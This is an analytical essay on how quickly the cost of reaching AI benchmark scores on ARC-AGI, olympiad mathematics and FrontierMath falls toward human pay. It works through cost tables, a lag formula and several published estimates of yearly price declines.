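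The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, slightly more than GPT-4o scored a year earlier by writing thousands of programs per puzzle. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and isn't trained before it sees a puzzle. It scores 20%, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. Greenblatt's result did become cheap, but partly through small programs that, unlike GPT-4o, can't write a sentence or fix a bug.

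### The same score on a home computer

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is much more useful than these models. In August 2026 it matched o3-preview's 87.5%, 20 months after OpenAI had needed 57 million tokens per puzzle to reach that score. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, anyone can download the 27B model's full weights under the Apache 2.0 licence and run them on a consumer machine.

ARC Prize lists no cost for the score, but we can estimate a rough ceiling. Artificial Analysis lists what appears to be an average price of $0.47 per million tokens and a context window (the most text the model can handle at once) of about 256,000 tokens. If Qwen filled that window on both of its attempts at a grid, the two would cost about 24 cents. Output tokens usually cost more than the average, but even at five times the price they would cost $1.20, well below human pay.

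Qwen scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, less than Gemini 3 Pro had scored with Poetiq's harness eight months earlier. So a model that can run on a home computer had matched the 2024 result but not the best result of 2025.

### ARC-AGI-3

Scores rose faster on the games than on either set of puzzles. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score in one of ARC Prize's two harnesses.

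The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: total cost |
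|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the Standard harness, maximum effort scored 45 points more than low effort and cost $12,000 less. With o3-preview, by contrast, a higher score meant a far larger bill. Maximum effort probably cost less because every move in a game costs money, and a model that thinks harder before each move makes fewer useless ones and finishes sooner. Cost rises with score when a system repeats whole attempts, but it doesn't have to when extra thinking prevents wasted moves.

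The choice of harness mattered even more than the effort. Keeping Astra's reasoning between moves raised its best score by 37 points and cut the cost by more than a quarter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old text, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Some of the apparent fall in cost therefore comes from running the same model in a better harness.

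Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, considered a score with such settings fair if the settings were general and available to every customer. He objected to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted that companies would use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

Astra used fewer actions than people but cost more. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, it averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median tester who completed the level. ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public, without selecting for puzzle skill, and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. A session covered about nine games, so testers earned $12.78 per game, or $17.78 if they completed it.

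Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $340 each, which was 19 to 27 times the human cost. Wages are the better basis for comparison here because an employer pays for a person's time, but ARC Prize also priced the electricity that a tester's brain would use, at 0.067 cents per game. Astra cost about half a million times that amount.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may not yet be cheap compared with human wages. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, but ARC Prize lists the scores without costs. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports $4 per task alongside the perfect score, but that figure comes from a different test, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and doesn't measure the cost of an ARC-AGI-3 game.

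List prices give a rough idea of how close the cheaper models are to matching the cost of a person. Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's result, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.37%. Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, or a tenth as much for text stored from earlier requests. If Sol used as many tokens as Astra did in its best run, a game would cost $34 to $68, still two to five times what a tester earned. If Sol used far fewer, it may already be cheaper than a person.

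### Days at the olympiad

The ARC tests all come from one organisation, so results from a second field are a useful check. In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check line by line, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. For the harder problems, AlphaProof generated variations and kept training on them until it found a proof. It took minutes on one problem and up to three days on others, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

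A year later, DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit, taking less than five hours for a task that had taken up to 72.

That change is in time rather than cost, so it isn't a lag in the sense used for ARC. A system can use a huge amount of computation in four and a half hours by running many attempts at once, and DeepMind said that Deep Think explored several lines of thought in parallel. Neither company published what it spent. Greenblatt suspected that some of the advances behind the gold medals came from much heavier spending relative to human cost, and the change in speed isn't evidence against that.

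The 2025 systems did need less specialised machinery. A model that reasons in ordinary language can also work on other kinds of problem, while AlphaProof needed problems and proofs written in Lean. Of all these cases, the olympiad gives the best evidence that an ability first reached through elaborate search later appeared in a more general system, but it tells us the least about price.

### The cases that haven't fallen

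The tests in this record are not a random sample. ARC-AGI-1 became famous because of o3-preview, and in 2025 the four largest American developers all reported ARC scores when they released models. A company has good reason to cut its costs on a test that its customers and rivals watch. A result that nobody has repeated cheaply also tends to drop out of the discussion, because there is no second price to compare with the first.

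The Artificial Analysis index, a broader measure that combines several tests of professional and technical work, helps a little with this problem. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at $1.01 per task, down from $6.24. That sixfold fall took about eleven weeks. Unlike the fall on ARC-AGI-1, it came almost entirely from cheaper tokens, which cost a fifth as much or less. A company can lower its price by accepting a smaller profit, so the saving in computation may be less than sixfold. GPT-6 Astra didn't use massive sampling to reach 57, so this example shows an expensive model becoming cheap rather than an expensive search becoming cheap.

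FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, remains an open case. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them on a fixed budget. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000. These results look much more like the o3-preview test than anything on ARC-AGI-3 does, because solving a few more problems cost far more money.

If the $220,000 covers every attempt, each solved problem cost about $44,000, including the failed attempts on the other 63. Nobody has a comparable price for human work on such problems. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used for its speedrun contributors, $44,000 pays for about 290 hours. Astra was already cheaper than a mathematician if each success would have taken the mathematician two months, but several times more expensive if it would have taken a week.

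## What falling prices predict about the next expensive result

A forecaster who sees a large bill, such as the one for the Erdős problems, can estimate how long it will take to fall to human pay. Let R be the human-cost ratio today and d the factor by which the price of the same result falls each year. After t years the ratio is R ÷ d^t, so it reaches 1 when

t = log R ÷ log d.

The lag, t, for a ratio of 1,000 is about 5 years if the price falls fourfold a year, 4.3 years if it falls fivefold, and 3 years if it falls tenfold.

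Because the formula uses logarithms, an error in the starting cost has a limited effect on the lag. If the true ratio is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the lag grows by one year if prices fall tenfold a year and by 1.7 years if they fall fourfold. An error in the yearly rate can matter much more. At a ratio of 1,000, a price that falls fourfold a year reaches human pay in five years, but one that falls 100-fold a year gets there in a year and a half.

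### Ord's five years

Ord made this calculation for o3-preview in January 2025. In his Forethought essay, he estimated that the large run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. Epoch AI's estimates suggested that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, while compute became about 1.4 times cheaper. Ord multiplied the two to get a fourfold annual fall in cost, so he expected the same performance to reach human cost in about five years, around 2030. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88% at human cost in less than six years.

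It took at most 14 months, because by then Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% for 52 cents. "Less than six years" was literally correct, but his five-year estimate was about four times too long. The formula would have given 14 months only if the price had fallen about 370-fold a year.

For a while the forecast had looked too optimistic. Ord (2025) posted on 2 April that many people had told him the price would quickly come down, but that it had since risen tenfold. The increase came from ARC Prize's switch to o1-pro's prices, which brought the figure to $30,000 per puzzle. If the price fell fourfold each year from there, the lag would be 6.6 years.

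Only the assumed price had changed, though. A better clue in the same thread was o3-mini, a small model that broke the trend of the o1 models with about a thousandth of o3-preview's compute. Ord was more impressed by it, and now less impressed by o3-preview, which was barely above that trend on the revised chart.

### Why the price fell faster

Ord's threefold figure is the yearly reduction in the compute developers needed to *train* a model to a given level. He warned that progress in running models might be faster or slower.

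The figure also leaves out the growth in training budgets. At the exchange rate Jones found for Hex, a fivefold annual increase in training compute cuts the search needed by a factor of about 6.6. If a run of the larger model costs √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much, the net saving is about threefold a year. Multiplying this by Ord's fourfold gives twelvefold, and a lag of 2.8 years. That is more than twice the actual lag, and the predicted lag would be longer still if the two effects overlap, as they may.

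A forecast based on cheaper computation also can't account for a new model that needs far less computation. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, used over 800 times fewer tokens than o3-preview's large run.

Such a large saving is less surprising when we consider how flat o3-preview's curve was. Suppose a system gains b points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a new model scores Δ points higher at every budget. The new model then reaches any old score for

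10^(Δ/b)

times less compute. o3-preview gained about 5.3 points per tenfold increase, so a model that was 10 points better would match its scores with about 77 times less. On SWE-bench Lite, where DeepSeek's model gained about 17 points per tenfold increase, the same improvement would save only a factor of four. Real improvements aren't equal at every budget, since no score can pass 100%. But the calculation shows why points from massive sampling can become cheap so suddenly: when the curve is flat, a small improvement in the model replaces a very large number of samples.

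Ord's rate was much more accurate for the six-sample run, which didn't use massive sampling. That run cost about five times what a person would charge. If prices fall fourfold each year, the predicted lag for its 75.7% score is 14 months, and the actual lag was at most 12. The close match may be luck, and it depends on the December 2025 estimate of $26 per puzzle. With the $200 that ARC Prize assumed in April 2025, the predicted lag would have been 2.7 years.

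ARC-AGI-1 may also have been unusually easy to train for, since developers can generate and check as many similar puzzles as they need. To the extent that this training explains the fall in price, prices should fall more slowly for work where developers can't generate and check practice problems.

### Rates on other tests

In February 2026 Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

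Epoch AI estimated very roughly that the price of a given level of AI ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year. In its hypothetical example, an AI can at first copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the faster rate, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached the same range from more data. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, for models on sale between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted

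log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time,

where the logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

The price fell five- to tenfold a year for GPQA-Diamond's science questions and a set of practice problems for AIME. The result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was similar but far less certain because it rested on 21 data points. Including models that weren't the best value for money made the fall smaller by almost a factor of two.

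The average also combines very different rates of decline for different score ranges on the same test. On GPQA-Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models may make more use of distillation or of designs that run only part of the model for each token. Diminishing returns near the top of the test would have a similar effect.

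Epoch AI has since estimated a faster decline. In a September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that this cost had fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, and that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing had never become cheaper that quickly.

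### A slower measure

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall using a different measure, the price per token at a constant ability rating. He combined 21,024 list prices with a rating for each model, estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

A 40% annual fall is only a 1.67-fold improvement, so closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 13.5 years. But Zhu's index covers the whole market, while a buyer who wants a particular score can pick the cheapest model that reaches it. When Zhu tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The price per token also doesn't reflect any saving from using fewer tokens.

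Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to the quantity used in the lag formula, but could not establish that it had fallen because every interval included zero. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to all earlier months, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data. Zhu therefore says his figures can't test their 13-fold estimate.

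Half of the fall in his study's main index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. A forecast that extends the trend by a few months could easily be too high or too low, because much depends on when the next cheap model appears.

The other reason is contamination. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose scores showed signs that models had trained on the questions. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the measured fall in price. With one way of handling measurement error, the annual decline went from 59% to 32%. When models have trained on a test's questions, the price of a high score can fall faster than the price of the ability the test is supposed to measure.

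The table shows how much the lag depends on the choice of rate.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in price | Lag for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per token across the market | 1.67-fold | 13.5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 13 years |
| Ord's assumption | 4-fold | 5 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 5- to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
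| Gundlach and colleagues, highest science scores | 31-fold | 2 years |
| Rate needed to match the ARC-AGI-1 lag | 370-fold | 1.2 years |

For a task with a fixed standard, the most sensible starting point is the estimates that prices fall five- to 13-fold a year, because they account for the tokens that models actually use. At those rates, a 1,000-fold drop would take about three to four years. The ARC result is a reason to expect a shorter lag when most of the cost comes from repeated sampling and developers can practise on similar problems.

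### Records that cost more each year

Although old scores become cheaper to reach, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models of the day on these tests was rising between threefold and 18-fold a year. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast.

If each year's record costs g times as much as the last and the human price of the test stays the same, the lag grows each year by

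log g ÷ log d.

If each new record costs three times as much as the last, and the price of matching an old score falls tenfold a year, each record takes about half a year longer to become cheap than the one before. If each record costs 18 times as much and the price falls fivefold a year, it takes 1.8 years longer. Cheap models could then fall further behind the record even though each old record keeps getting cheaper to match.

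The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* treats these two trends as a problem for anyone preparing for new AI abilities. A tester with a small budget may not see an ability until it is already cheap enough for many people to use.

So far, the most capable downloadable models haven't fallen far behind the best closed ones. In 2026 Epoch AI found that since January they had trailed by an average of four months on its index of general capability. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a gap of six to seven months in October. These gaps are much shorter than the lags in the table, but they measure differences in capability, not how the cost of running a model compares with human pay. A downloadable model may still be expensive to run.

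Catching up may also depend on someone else having paid for the first result. According to Epoch AI, two of the main ways developers with less compute keep up are copying the leaders' innovations and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. It thinks these methods mainly help developers catch up, and that they would need their own advances in algorithms and data to take the lead.

### Two expensive results from 2026

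In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3 cost 19 to 27 times what human testers earned. If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, the formula gives a lag of 14 months to two years, so the cost of that score should fall to the human level between about November 2027 and September 2028.

The price of the next expensive result will probably fall sooner, since GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Astra's score within four weeks and its tokens are much cheaper. As with o3-preview, the next model may cut the cost by more than any yearly trend would suggest.

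The Erdős problems are harder to forecast. Astra's solutions cost about $44,000 each, counting failed attempts. If a mathematician needed 40 hours per problem at $150 an hour, the human price would be $6,000, and Astra's would be about 7 times as high. At the same rates of price decline, Astra's price would fall to the human level in 9 to 15 months. But the human price is a guess, and a later model may have been trained on Astra's solutions, so a fair test would need new problems of similar difficulty.

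The formula also gives no date for the 63 problems that Astra didn't solve, because the calculation requires the cost of a successful solution.

### Prices are not costs

All these rates come from prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to how much computation a task needs. Zhu notes that list prices leave out discounts, so they don't show what large customers pay.

In an earlier forum post, Gundlach and colleagues explained why the cause of falling prices matters for forecasts. Competition can lower prices only until sellers have little profit left, while technical progress may continue for much longer. To separate the two, they looked at models that anyone can download and sell access to, since competition should keep profits on those low. In *The Price of Progress*, they used the same approach and also divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a price decline of about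 threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Adding back Ord's 1.4-fold a year for hardware gives about fourfold a year, the rate he assumed in January 2025. His assumption therefore looks reasonable as an estimate of general technical progress, but it failed as a forecast for o3-preview's large run.

Prices can also rise while costs fall, if demand grows faster than capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens seems to grow about tenfold. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain, but if they are right, access to the best models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. A later estimate in *Data Insights* is that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, still well below the estimated growth in demand.

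In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices for the cheapest class of models halved every 1.1 years, while those for flagship models showed almost no steady decline. Du attributes this to the higher prices of reasoning models, which averaged 31.5 times those of other models. The model that first produces an expensive result may therefore never get cheaper, and the result is more likely to become affordable when a cheaper model can match it.

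### From one test to all human work

Much of the fall in price has come from replacing large models with smaller ones. If Epoch AI is right that very small models can't be capable general agents, this method can lower prices only so far. Epoch AI also warns that measuring ability by benchmarks may make the declines look faster than they are.

Grid puzzles seem to need only very small models, since one with seven million parameters solved 45% of them, but office work may need much larger ones. Once models can't shrink further, savings have to come from cheaper hardware, faster software or shorter answers. Hardware alone, improving 1.4-fold a year, would take almost seven years to close a tenfold price gap.

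The price of AI may also fall at different rates for different tasks within a job. Suppose a job has ten parts, and a person charges $10 for each. For nine of them, AI costs ten times as much as the person, but its price falls tenfold a year. For the tenth, it costs 1,000 times as much, and its price only halves each year. AI matches the person's price on the nine parts after one year. But the tenth part starts at $10,000, and AI can't match the person's $100 price for the whole job until the tenth part's price has fallen 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 years. In the meantime, an employer would use AI for nine parts and pay a person for the tenth. Someone who looked only at a benchmark of the nine easier parts would have expected AI to match the person's price for the whole job in a year.

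The formula can't be applied to human work in general because it needs a starting price, and no system can do all of that work at any price. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index, but none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.
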